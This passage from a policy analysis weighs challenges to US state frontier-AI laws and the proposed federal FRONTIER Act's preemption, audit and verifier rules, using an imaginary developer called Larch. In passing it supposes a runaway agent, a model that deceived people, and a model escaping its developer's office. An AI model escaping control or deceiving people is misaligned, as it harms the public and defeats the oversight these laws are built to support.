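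No judge ruled on any of these claims. In May, Colorado replaced the act with SB 26-189, which Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) describes as a lighter framework focused on disclosure. The lawsuits may have helped persuade legislators, but legislators had been arguing about revisions since 2024 and had already delayed the act, so they might have changed it anyway.

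The episode shows that federal pressure can help change a state's law without setting a precedent that other states have to follow. The FTC objected to the new version within weeks, so a state may not end the dispute by backing down.

The department's equal protection claim wouldn't help Larch in Illinois, because the state's audit requirement doesn't classify anyone by race or sex. xAI's other claims are more relevant, because a frontier developer could argue that the audit compels speech or burdens trade between states.

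### A Minnesota law goes to an appeals court

xAI took another state to court in July. Minnesota had banned AI tools that turn pictures of real people into fake nude images, with penalties of up to $500,000 per violation. The law was due to start on August 1. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that the company filed its complaint on July 27 and asked for an emergency order two days later, arguing that the ban restricted far more speech than the First Amendment allows. The Justice Department filed in support of xAI in August, as Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, reports.

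On September 4, the judge refused to block the law, partly because xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed it. The judge also found that xAI hadn't shown it would suffer irreparable harm and that the public interest "tips steeply" toward the state, according to CBS News' *Minnesota's AI nudification ban can go into effect during Musk lawsuit*. xAI appealed the same day. By October 2, a federal appeals court had temporarily blocked the law, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

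A temporary order lets a company avoid a law's penalties while the case continues, but it doesn't settle whether the law is constitutional.

New York's frontier law starts on January 1, 2027, and Governor Hochul signed its final amendments in March 2026. A developer that sued in December would have waited about eight months, which a judge could hold against it, though the Minnesota appeal suggests that delay isn't always fatal. Illinois's audit duty doesn't begin until 2028, so Larch has more time to sue there, but a court might consider a suit premature if Larch can't yet say what the audit will require it to reveal.

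### Pigs, melons and laws that reach across state lines

Trump's order directs the task force to consider whether state laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade among the states. Courts have long inferred from this that states can't interfere too much with that trade, even if Congress has passed no law on the subject. This limit is called the dormant Commerce Clause.

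Courts almost always strike down state laws that favor local businesses over outsiders. They can also strike down a neutral law if its burden on interstate trade is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. This test comes from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a case about a company that grew cantaloupes in Arizona and packed them 31 miles away in California. Arizona ordered the company to pack them in Arizona, mainly so the state would get credit for good melons. Complying would have required a new packing plant costing about $200,000. The Supreme Court ruled for the company.

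Some challengers wanted a third rule, which would strike down almost any state law that in practice controlled business in other states. The Supreme Court rejected it in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers had spent their lives in very small pens. California imports nearly all its pork, so farmers in Iowa and North Carolina would have to pay for larger pens or lose Californian customers. All nine justices agreed that these effects outside California weren't enough to make the law unconstitutional.

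The Court upheld the ban 5–4 but divided over the *Pike* test. Some justices in the majority thought the producers hadn't shown a substantial burden on interstate trade. Others thought judges had no sensible way to weigh money against moral objections to cruelty. The four dissenters thought the producers had alleged enough of a burden for the case to continue. *Pike* therefore survives, but challenges that rely on it are hard to win.

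Larch would struggle to show discrimination. Illinois's law applies equally to developers in Chicago and San Francisco. Most frontier developers are in California, so out-of-state companies will bear most of the cost, but that alone doesn't prove discrimination. In 1978, the Supreme Court upheld a Maryland law that barred oil refiners from running gas stations, although all the refiners were from out of state.

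A *Pike* challenge would probably fail too. Even if Larch's Illinois audit cost $3 million, that would be 0.5% of its revenue, and Illinois could point to the benefit of preventing a disaster. Larch might answer that the audit checks only whether the company keeps its own promises and does little for safety. A judge may agree that the benefit is modest and still not find the burden clearly excessive. The challenge would be stronger if state laws contradicted each other, but the three frontier laws don't.

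Larch's best argument may concern unreleased models. All three states require regular summaries of the risks from Larch's internal use of its models, even if that use happens entirely at an office in California. California can regulate what happens there, but Larch could argue that New York and Illinois are regulating conduct with no connection to them. The pork case didn't rule out every objection of that kind. Those states would reply that Larch does business with their residents and that a model escaping from its office could harm them. There is no close precedent, but a win would probably free Larch only from reporting on internal use to those two states.

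### When a state can make a company speak

The First Amendment is a more serious threat to the frontier laws because they rely heavily on requiring companies to report and publish information. It limits the government's power to compel speech as well as restrict it.

In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), an Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require him to add that fact. Under the Court's test, which is easy for a state to pass, a state can make a business disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate purpose, such as preventing deception, and isn't unduly burdensome.

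The Court showed the limits of *Zauderer* in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required certain clinics that oppose abortion to post a notice telling women that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Court held 5–4 that *Zauderer* didn't apply, because the notice wasn't about the clinics' own services and abortion was a controversial subject. It also noted that California could have advertised the services itself.

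If *Zauderer* doesn't apply, a state must meet a stricter test. For ordinary commercial speech, such as advertising, it must show that the law directly serves a substantial interest without going much further than necessary. For most other compelled speech, it must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass that test.

*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) is the most troublesome precedent for SB 53. California had required large social media companies to report twice a year on how they defined and dealt with hate speech, extremism, disinformation and similar content. The state argued that this was factual reporting about a product, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, disagreed. It reasoned that a company takes a position on a controversial subject when it explains what it counts as hate speech, and that the reports did more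 than describe the terms of a sale. The court found the reporting requirement likely unconstitutional, and the state later agreed not to enforce it.

The same court reached a similar result that year in *NetChoice v. Bonta*. California had required online businesses to assess whether their products might expose children to harmful material, plan how to reduce that risk, and give their reports to the state on request. The businesses didn't have to publish the reports, but the court found that the state was still compelling speech, because a business had to form and write down an opinion about harmful content. Keeping a report confidential therefore doesn't remove the First Amendment problem.

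### Lawsuits over training data and climate risk

Two other California disputes involve disclosures more like those in the frontier laws. The state's AB 2013, in force since January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including where the data came from and whether it contains copyrighted or personal information.

xAI sued just before the law took effect. It claimed that its choice of data was a trade secret, that publishing it would destroy its value, and that the state would thereby be taking its property without payment. It also claimed that the law compelled speech and was too vague. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued. xAI had described its secrets too generally to persuade the judge that complying would give them away.

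Larch would have a weaker trade-secret claim against the frontier laws because they let developers redact trade secrets, while AB 2013 has no comparable exception. A judge who wasn't convinced that AB 2013 takes a company's secrets is unlikely to be convinced that SB 53 does. The speech claim is harder to compare because AB 2013 requires developers to disclose facts, such as a dataset's origin, while an assessment of catastrophic risk is partly a judgment.

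The climate litigation involves both kinds of information. Under SB 253, companies with revenue above $1 billion that do business in California must disclose their greenhouse gas emissions. Under SB 261, those with revenue above $500 million must publish reports on how climate change could hurt them financially and what they are doing about it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups challenged both laws.

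A federal judge dismissed the business groups' Commerce Clause claim in February 2025, which is encouraging for state disclosure laws that reach companies across the country. In August, the judge also refused to block the laws on First Amendment grounds, finding that the state had an adequate interest in giving investors reliable information. The groups appealed. In November, the Ninth Circuit blocked SB 261 while it considered the appeal, but left SB 253 in force. It heard arguments in January 2026.

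The appeals court gave no reasons for its order. It may have concluded that a state can demand figures but not predictions, but the difference in deadlines could explain the order just as well. SB 261's first reports were due within weeks, while companies had until later in 2026 to report emissions.

### Applying the speech cases to Larch

**Incident reports** should be the hardest part of the frontier laws to overturn. A report on Larch's runaway agent would need only a few basic details, and governments have long required similar reports about workplace injuries and defective cars. Larch may dispute whether its model "deceived" anyone, but it would mostly be reporting facts about its own product to the officials responsible for public safety.

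**Published frameworks** are more open to legal challenge. The number of people who can copy Larch's weights is a fact about its operations, but its explanation of how it decides that a risk is catastrophic is an opinion on a subject about which experts disagree. Larch could compare giving that explanation to defining hate speech in *X Corp.* It can write that it considers the danger remote, but social media companies could also choose their own definitions, and the Ninth Circuit still objected.

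California has some good answers. Whether a filter stops dangerous biology questions is mainly a technical matter, unlike the political question of what counts as hate speech. The framework describes a product that customers are buying, which helps the state defend it as commercial speech. The state also has a stronger interest in preventing mass deaths than in revealing how websites moderate posts. A court that agreed might apply *Zauderer*, or find that the law survives a stricter test. Documents about unreleased models would be harder to defend as commercial speech because Larch isn't selling those models.

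The duty to follow the framework raises a different question, because when California penalizes Larch for adding three people to its access list, it is regulating what Larch did. But the duty applies only if Larch has written a framework, so if a court struck down the requirement to write one, Larch might avoid the duty by withdrawing its framework.

**Audits** combine conduct and speech. Hiring an auditor, letting it inspect the access list and keeping records are mostly conduct, which states can regulate more freely. The auditor writes the report, but Illinois requires Larch to publish a summary and a redacted copy of it. That requirement is the main difficulty, because it makes Larch distribute someone else's criticism.

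*National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015), a federal case about minerals, suggests how a court might separate these duties. Congress had told companies to investigate whether minerals in their products had financed armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Companies that couldn't rule this out had to state that their products had not been found to be "DRC conflict free". The appeals court struck down the compelled statement because it made companies confess moral responsibility for a war, but left the duties to investigate and report in place.

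A judge who objected to Illinois's publication requirement could likewise strike it and keep the audit. The state could then easily amend the law to publish the reports itself, which would give the public the same information without making Larch speak.

A developer would find it much harder to overturn a whole statute. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a First Amendment challenge to an entire law must show that its unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. Larch would have to address the incident reports and whistleblower protections as well as the risk assessments it objects to. It would have a better chance if it challenged particular provisions. New York and Illinois also fall under different federal appeals courts from California, so a requirement struck down in California could survive in the other two states, at least until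 the Supreme Court intervened.

A company that defeats a state AI law on free speech grounds may also limit a national standard more than it wants. Congress can authorize state laws that would otherwise violate the dormant Commerce Clause, but neither Congress nor a state can override the First Amendment. If courts decided that California couldn't make Larch publish its views on catastrophic risk, a federal statute with the same requirement would face the same objection.

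## What would the FRONTIER Act leave to the states?

The FRONTIER Act, as Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July 2026, would stop states from making AI developers disclose catastrophic risks, hire outside auditors or report incidents. State attorneys general could still help enforce the federal versions of those duties. In November, Trahan proposed a revision that would make the federal requirements a minimum and allow more protective state laws.

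### From a ten-year moratorium to a bill on frontier AI

The first attempts at preemption offered little in exchange. A moratorium in a budget bill would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years without setting federal safety rules to replace theirs. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025, Broadband Breakfast reports, though some of the 99 may have objected only to the lack of federal rules rather than to preemption itself. A similar measure for the annual defense bill failed that December.

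On March 20, 2026, the White House sent Congress a legislative framework. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the framework says states shouldn't regulate AI development, which it calls "an inherently interstate phenomenon", or penalize developers for what other people do illegally with their models. But it would let states keep enforcing general child-protection laws, including against AI-generated abuse material.

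Obernolte, a California Republican, had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support preemption, according to LawAI, a legal research group. He found Trahan, of Massachusetts, who wrote that the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her. On June 4 they released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) explains that the draft would have overridden state laws on how developers build AI models, and that this provision would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it. States could still have regulated how people use AI. Trahan's office said the draft would preempt California's law on training-data summaries and parts of its watermarking law, and would make frontier safety a federal matter. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) also concluded that it could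 preempt the three frontier laws.

Critics objected to both the draft's safety provisions and its freeze on state laws. A safety group thought the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In a letter quoted by Broadband Breakfast, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that the technology industry would "almost certainly weaponize" the freeze in court. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, argued that overriding state AI laws would take a bipartisan deal even with all three branches of the federal government involved.

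Most of the draft then became 11 smaller bills, which the House Science Committee approved in July. The frontier safety rules went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Obernolte said the act would give developers "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill had five original cosponsors. By mid-November it had 11, from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

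### Which developers the bill would cover

The bill's text, from the U.S. House of Representatives, sets three tiers of requirements. Every developer of a frontier model would have to publish release reports and report incidents. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending would also need a framework and a compliance audit. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would need an IVO as well. The bill counts revenue and spending over the preceding 36 months, whereas the state laws count one year's revenue and do not count spending.

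The difference matters for companies near the thresholds. The table compares Larch with three other imaginary developers, each of which has trained a frontier model.

| Developer | Revenue | AI spending over 36 months | Main duties under the state laws | Main duties under the FRONTIER Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alder | $100 million over 36 months | $2 billion | Release and incident reports | Framework and compliance audit |
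| Larch | $600 million last year | $2 billion | Framework, and Illinois's compliance audit | Framework and compliance audit |
| Rowan | $600 million last year | $800 million | Framework, and Illinois's compliance audit | Release and incident reports |
| Oak | $3 billion last year, $6 billion over 36 months | $12 billion | Framework, and Illinois's compliance audit | Framework, compliance audit and IVO |

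Alder's case is the best argument for the federal thresholds. Alder has spent enough to build a dangerous model, but its revenue is too low for any state to require it to have a framework or an audit. The federal bill would cover it, but a start-up with no sales would still fall outside the bill's upper tiers, however much it spent.

The federal bill would benefit Rowan more than the public might like. If federal law displaced the state laws, Rowan would no longer have to publish a framework or hire an auditor. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the thresholds by regulation but couldn't lower them, so only Congress could make Rowan subject to such requirements again.

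The FRONTIER Act would replace Larch's Illinois compliance audit with a federal one. Much of the wording is the same, including the limit on recommendations that leaves an auditor no obvious place to mention the hole in Larch's filter. The federal version improves on Illinois's in two ways. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days, and another clause seems to entitle that official to an unredacted copy of anything Larch publishes with redactions.

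### Adequacy assessments for the largest developers

Suppose Oak's filter has the same hole as Larch's. Oak would have to hire a federally licensed IVO to judge whether its safeguards are good enough, which no state currently requires. The IVO could see unredacted records and question staff, and its work would cover models that Oak uses only internally.

At least every six months, the IVO would send a report to Oak and the Under Secretary at the same time. Oak would have 14 days to explain how it would carry out any corrections, and the IVO would have another seven days to say whether that plan was adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, Oak would give the Under Secretary its response with the IVO's opinion, and publish a redacted copy of the report. If the IVO later learned something that undermined its conclusions, it would have seven days to send a supplement.

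The text doesn't directly order Oak to make the corrections. It leaves the Under Secretary to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory.

The bill's test weighs the model's expected benefits against its catastrophic risk, counting the probability and size of each. Suppose an IVO estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that someone will use the French-language hole in an attack that kills 100,000 people, which is an average of 10 deaths a year. If the IVO also expects the model to save 200 lives a year through medical research, the benefits are far greater than the risk, and Oak could pass without fixing the hole.

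That is a weakness in the test, because Oak might be able to fix the filter in a week and keep all the benefits. A stricter test would ask whether Oak had taken every precaution that was worth its cost. The Under Secretary could perhaps add a test like this when setting minimum requirements for assessments. The numbers would also be far less certain in practice, and an IVO that wanted to keep Oak's business could choose ones that favor Oak.

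The bill has some protection against lenient IVOs, though Oak would still choose its IVO. To get a license, an IVO would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit its proposed methods for approval. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the license if models the IVO had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the IVO had identified the problem, recommended an adequate correction and been ignored. The Under Secretary could also order another assessment to check the first, much as the researchers in Gujarat rechecked the auditors' pollution readings.

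A more basic risk is that the largest developers may never need an adequacy assessment. Oak's duty to get one would begin one year after the Under Secretary first licensed an IVO with room for a client, but the bill sets a deadline only for writing the licensing rules, not for issuing a license. If an administration never licensed anyone, the July version would still stop states from requiring an assessment.

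### Immunity for licensed verifiers

The bill would make a licensed IVO immune under federal and state law from claims over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed. If an IVO carelessly failed to test Oak's filter in French, and someone used the model to help release a pathogen in Chicago, the victims could sue Oak under ordinary Illinois law but couldn't sue the IVO for carelessness.

The only exception would be a federal lawsuit for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct. The bill borrows its definition of willful misconduct from a law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. Victims would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the IVO acted intentionally for a wrongful purpose and disregarded a very serious risk. An IVO that followed its legal obligations couldn't be liable, and a business that lost only money or property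 couldn't sue it.

Some protection from lawsuits is reasonable. An IVO might charge a few million dollars for an assessment and face billions in claims if it missed something, so good firms might refuse the work or fail to find insurance. But the fear of lawsuits also makes auditors careful. The bill would rely instead on the threat of losing a license, which works only if the Under Secretary investigates bad assessments. Congress could instead cap an IVO's liability or require it to carry insurance, which would preserve some of the incentive to be careful that immunity removes.

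The immunity applies only to IVOs with a federal license, so an organization that California designated as an IVO would also need a federal license to get it.

### What state attorneys general could do

The bill would give states a way to enforce the federal rules. An attorney general who opted in would receive incident reports, summaries of the risks from internal use, redacted audit reports and the IVOs' assessments. Larch could file one incident report with the Commerce Department, and Illinois, New York and California could all read it, which would remove most of the duplicate paperwork.

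Those attorneys general could also sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. If Larch kept three unauthorized people on its access list for a week, the maximum would be at least $7 million, more than New York or Illinois could seek for a single violation. The attorneys general could ask a court to order Larch to comply as well.

The states' power to sue would depend partly on the federal government. A state would normally have to notify federal officials before suing. While the U.S. attorney general had a case pending over the same violations, the state couldn't file its own, and any case it had already filed would pause. The state could resume its case if the federal one ended without a binding decision on the merits. A lenient federal settlement that a court made binding might therefore prevent the state from seeking more.

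States would have no part in the Commerce Secretary's emergency orders, which would take effect as soon as a company received them. A company could challenge a provisional order in court only on constitutional grounds until a final order followed it. Disobeying either kind of order could cost $10 million a day, and willful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

The power would also limit the federal government, because no other official, including the president, could restrict a model on the ground that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. LawAI has criticized the use of older powers that were not designed for frontier AI and that give companies no due process. Export restrictions led Anthropic to halt access to two of its models from June 12 until July 1, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

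### What section 9 would displace

Under Section 9 of the July version, no state could "adopt or enforce" a law that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification of how developers manage that risk, and incident reporting.

The word "new" is hard to interpret. It could mean obligations that a state creates after the federal act becomes law. SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 would then remain in force, but California couldn't shorten its reporting deadline to 48 hours. It could also mean any obligation that federal law doesn't already impose. On that reading, Illinois could keep requiring Larch to have an audit that matched the federal one, but it couldn't require Rowan to have any audit. Or the word could have almost no effect, and the act would preempt every state obligation in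 the three subjects.

The word "enforce" favors the broader readings, since a ban on only future laws could mostly have relied on "adopt". The summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office also supports them, because it names the three state laws as the clause's targets. But a judge might give little weight to a document from one representative's office, and the same summary repeats the word "new". Illinois could argue that its law had already been enacted, while Larch could answer that the audit duty is new because it doesn't start until 2028. Congress could prevent this dispute by deleting "new" or listing the laws it means to displace.

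The table assumes that section 9 reaches existing laws.

| State law | What section 9 would probably displace | What would probably survive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | Framework, release report and incident reports | Protection for whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | Framework, release report and incident reports | Statement of offices and owners |
| Illinois SB 315 | Framework, release report, incident reports and annual audit | Protection for whistleblowers, and statement of offices and owners |
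| California SB 813 | Nothing, because it puts no duties on developers | Designation of IVOs |
| California AB 1405 | Probably nothing, because its duties fall on auditors | Registration and rules of conduct |

The July bill has no whistleblower protections, although Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists them among the provisions of the June draft. The surviving state protections would therefore matter, but some might cover less than they do now. For example, an employee protected for reporting a violation of SB 53 would have fewer kinds of violation to report if most of SB 53 no longer applied.

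AB 1405 is the closest case. Outside auditing is one of the subjects in section 9, but the ban covers only obligations on developers. Larch could reply that a rule on who may audit it limits whom it can hire, and is really a rule about Larch. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument when it stopped California from regulating slaughterhouses by banning the sale of their meat. Still, California could answer that Congress chose the word "developers" and could easily have added "auditors". (The bill's definition includes anyone who trains a model for internal use, so an audit firm with a small model of its own might technically count as a developer. Congress probably didn't intend that.)

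Even if AB 1405 survived, it could lose most of its relevance to frontier AI, because it covers only audits of controls that state law makes necessary. If section 9 displaced SB 53's duty to have a framework, state law would no longer make Larch's filter and access list necessary, and the auditor who checks them might not have to register.

### Safety standards without a way to check them

Section 9 doesn't mention safety standards, so a state could apparently require every biology filter to stop 95% of dangerous requests in any language. But it couldn't require Larch to report a failure, publish test results or hire someone to test the filter. The state would have to find out whether the filter met the standard through an ordinary investigation. It might also be able to order an emergency shutdown, as the California plan recommends, because shutdowns aren't among the three subjects in Section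 9.

Developers would probably challenge both. They could argue that a state standard interferes with the federal system of frameworks and IVOs, or that a state shutdown interferes with the limits on federal emergency orders. They could also cite a clause that lets states regulate companies that deploy AI, as long as the rules put no substantive obligations on developers over training, evaluation or release. A court might treat that condition as a sign of what Congress intended, even though it only limits one exception and doesn't itself ban such obligations.

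The bill expressly leaves several other powers to the states. They could apply general laws that don't target AI developers, which should preserve ordinary negligence suits. They could protect minors, so California's child-safety audits for chatbots would probably survive. They could also set rules for their own purchases. For example, California could refuse to buy Larch's model until an outside assessor had tested the filter in French, even though it couldn't require the same test of every developer.

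Section 9 covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", with no minimum amount of harm. A state might therefore be unable to make developers report chatbots that injure adults one at a time, even though the federal bill wouldn't require those reports. An exception might allow the state rule if the rule applied to companies that deploy the chatbots, but many companies both build and deploy them.

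Section 9 could also end state duties before the federal ones begin. It has no delayed start, so it would apply as soon as the president signed the bill. Federal frameworks and audits wouldn't be due for a year, and the Commerce Department would have 180 days to set up its system for incident reports. If section 9 covered SB 53, California would lose the power to enforce Larch's framework months before Larch needed a federal one. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement took effect.

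Section 9 of the July text has no expiry date either, so it would preempt state laws until Congress changed the law. In the June draft, preemption ended after three years unless Congress renewed it. Keith reports that at the December debate, the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia criticized a three-year provision in the bill and called three years "a lifetime in AI". His objection applies more strongly to the July text, though that text covers fewer subjects.

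### Who would decide what is more protective

On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a revised bill with "floor preemption". The bill would leave in place state laws that are more protective than the federal one and override weaker ones, Broadband Breakfast reports. She had not released the full text by the end of November. The revised bill would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement, according to Lau and colleagues' summary of a Politico report.

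State and federal reporting rules can be difficult to compare. California's 15-day deadline is weaker than the federal 72 hours, so the Act would presumably preempt it. New York's deadline matches the federal one, but New York doesn't require a report of stolen weights until someone is hurt, so its rule is weaker overall. If California adopted a 48-hour deadline without widening its definition of an incident, its rule would be faster than the federal one but cover fewer events. A court could keep the faster deadline for the events California covers, or compare the two rules as a whole and reject California's.

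Illinois's audit requirement is harder still to compare with the federal one, because which is stricter depends on the company. The two are about equally strict for Larch. Federal law is stricter for Alder, since Illinois requires nothing of it, and Illinois law is stricter for Rowan, since federal law doesn't require it to have an audit. The sensible solution is to compare the laws company by company. A judge who compared them as a whole might exempt Rowan from the Illinois audit too, leaving it with no required audit.

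People can also disagree about what a law protects. Suppose California assigned Larch an auditor and gave it access to an unreleased model. The state would call this more protective, because Larch couldn't choose a lenient auditor. Larch might call it less protective, because another outsider could steal or leak the model.

If the revised bill doesn't say who decides, judges will, probably after a developer sues or uses preemption as a defense against a penalty. That could take years and produce different answers in different parts of the country. Congress could instead let the Under Secretary decide in advance. Similarly, under a 1999 financial privacy law, a federal agency determines which state laws give people greater protection, and those laws remain in force. Deciding in advance would be faster, but an administration hostile to state AI laws could decide that few of them qualify.

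A better rule might presume that a stricter state duty survives unless a company can't obey both laws, and require laws to be compared duty by duty, not as whole statutes. Larch would then have to meet the earlier deadline and use the wider definition, whether each came from federal or state law. The bill could also direct states to accept the federal audit for everything it covers, and to require or pay for only what it leaves out. Without such a provision, a federal floor would preserve state safeguards but might also leave companies with duplicate audits.

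### The arguments for a ceiling and a floor

Schruers, who wants one national standard, told the December panel that preemption isn't a goal "for its own sake". Uniformity is a reasonable aim for a product available everywhere at once. A single regulator could also build up scarce expertise and keep sensitive information about unreleased models in fewer places.

The strongest argument for the July version, though, is that it would add duties. Oak would face an adequacy assessment at least twice a year, Alder would need its first framework, and developers would have to report stolen weights even if nobody had been hurt yet. If Republicans and developers would accept those duties only in exchange for a ceiling, the public might be safer under that deal than under the existing state laws. But Saxena reports that Rep. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, saw support for disclosure and outside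 audits from both large developers and safety advocates, which suggests that a smaller concession might be enough.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* describes a narrower emergency power than the FRONTIER Act's, because the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model. This would protect developers from a rash or political decision, but it could delay the response if a model had already escaped. Anthropic would be subject to the law, so it has an interest in a weaker one, although its draft also includes independent evaluators and whistleblower protections.

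Supporters of a federal floor point to how little Congress has done. Fiefia called the states "laboratories of democracy" whose experiments could give Congress examples to build on. Much of the FRONTIER Act's audit section uses the same language as Illinois's law, which gives his argument some support. He would still leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, so he opposes the Act less fully than his remarks about preemption suggest. The Act's July version would block the safety plans and incident reports that his own bill, HB 286, would require for frontier models, but probably not the bill's child-protection plans for chatbots.

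A floor also guards against weak federal enforcement. Under the July version, one appointed official would write the requirements for frameworks, license the IVOs and decide when to order a second assessment. If that official did the job badly, states could still sue over violations of the federal rules, but they couldn't write better ones. Recent leadership turnover at the government's testing center makes this a practical concern.

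The drawback of a floor is that the strictest large state could set the national rule, since Larch is unlikely to run a separate safety program for California. People in other states would have no vote on that rule. This objection is weaker for a rule that only requires Larch to test its own model more carefully, because residents of other states would benefit without changing anything.

### A federal review before release

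Rep. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced the American AI Security Act on November 10 with Rep. Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. The bill would create a different kind of check by requiring developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to certain powerful models before releasing or substantially changing them. The agency would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

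The NSA would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30. A developer generally couldn't release its model until it had carried out the agency's recommendations, but it could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. This would prevent a slow agency from delaying a harmless model indefinitely, but a dangerous model could be released if the agency didn't have enough staff to finish in time.

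Gottheimer argues that private testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. This is a good argument for having the government test a model's knowledge of weapons, where the most informative questions may be classified. Government testers might well try Larch's filter in French, and they could stop the release until Larch fixed it. But a test before release wouldn't show whether Larch kept its access list short for the next six months or whether its managers ignored later warnings, so an auditor would still have to check both.

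MeriTalk mentions no clause on state laws. If the bill has none, Larch would probably have to undergo both the federal review and Illinois's audit, because it could comply with both and they examine mostly different things. If Congress combined Gottheimer's review with a ceiling like section 9, the review could become the only adequacy check on a developer of Larch's size.

### Prospects in the new Congress

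In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing on H.R. 9925 in November and thought Congress could combine the various AI bills for a floor vote in December, a month before H.R. 9925 would lapse. Trahan's revision, which Obernolte had not signed on to, has since made it uncertain whether the bill's authors still agree.

Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the next House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. They could pass a floor through the House without Republican votes. In the Senate, they would need at least four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that normally end debate. President Trump wants a single "minimally burdensome" standard and could veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so if everyone voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. A floor could therefore pass the House fairly easily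 but would be hard to enact, while supporters of a ceiling would have to persuade Democrats who don't want to weaken their states' laws.

Current and incoming members of Congress also have their own proposals. Sen. Maria Cantwell, who could return as chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, released a framework in October that calls for federal safety standards, continuous testing by government and independent experts, and audits before release, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Requiring audits before release would go further than the FRONTIER Act, which lets a developer release a model before an IVO has assessed it. Republican Sens. John Thune and Ted Cruz have drafted a bill on catastrophic risk with Democratic Sen. Amy Klobuchar, The News International reports. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 as a California state senator, will join the House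 in January and wants independently verified federal safety standards.

Other members want more drastic measures. Crowell & Moring lists a bill to pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists, and another to require shutdown mechanisms. The firm expects the Democratic majorities to push for legislation but considers its scope and timing uncertain under divided government. A narrower agreement may be easier, because members of both parties have supported outside audits and incident reporting. Congress could require these and leave the argument about state laws for later. The main obstacle is probably that industry would have to accept new federal rules without the preemption it wants.

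None of the three speakers at the December debate predicted a comprehensive law soon. Fiefia wasn't confident that Congress could pass one within 12 months, Alan Butler of EPIC didn't expect a bill to become law in that time, and Schruers expected some movement but questioned how broad it would be. If they are right, Congress still won't have decided whether to replace Illinois's audit requirement when Larch is only a few weeks from its start.

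## How have other fields made one audit serve several regulators?

Regulators can share an audit without waiting for Congress to settle the argument over preemption. Federal agencies, medical device regulators and state insurance departments already rely on checks that others carried out. Car emissions law instead limits the number of standards a manufacturer can face.

| | Federal grants | Medical devices | Insurers | Car emissions |
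| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who sets the standard | The White House budget office and Congress's audit agency | Five national regulators, building on an international standard | State regulators, through their national association | The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and California |
| Who approves the auditor | Nobody, but the auditor must meet government auditing standards | The five regulators jointly | A committee of state regulators, which accredits each state's examiners | There is no outside auditor. Manufacturers test, and EPA and California certify |
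| Who receives the report | A central federal database | The regulators of the countries where the device is sold | The insurer's home state, and other states that accept its report | EPA and California |
| Who may demand more | Any federal agency, at its own expense | Any of the five regulators | Any state | California, with EPA's permission. Other states may copy California |

### One audit for all of a city's federal grants

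Before the Single Audit Act of 1984, a city with grants from several federal agencies could face a separate audit for each one. The Act replaced these with one audit of the whole organization. The Office of Management and Budget's *2 CFR Part 200 Subpart F* (2026) now requires this audit for governments, universities and nonprofits that spend at least $1 million in federal awards in a year.

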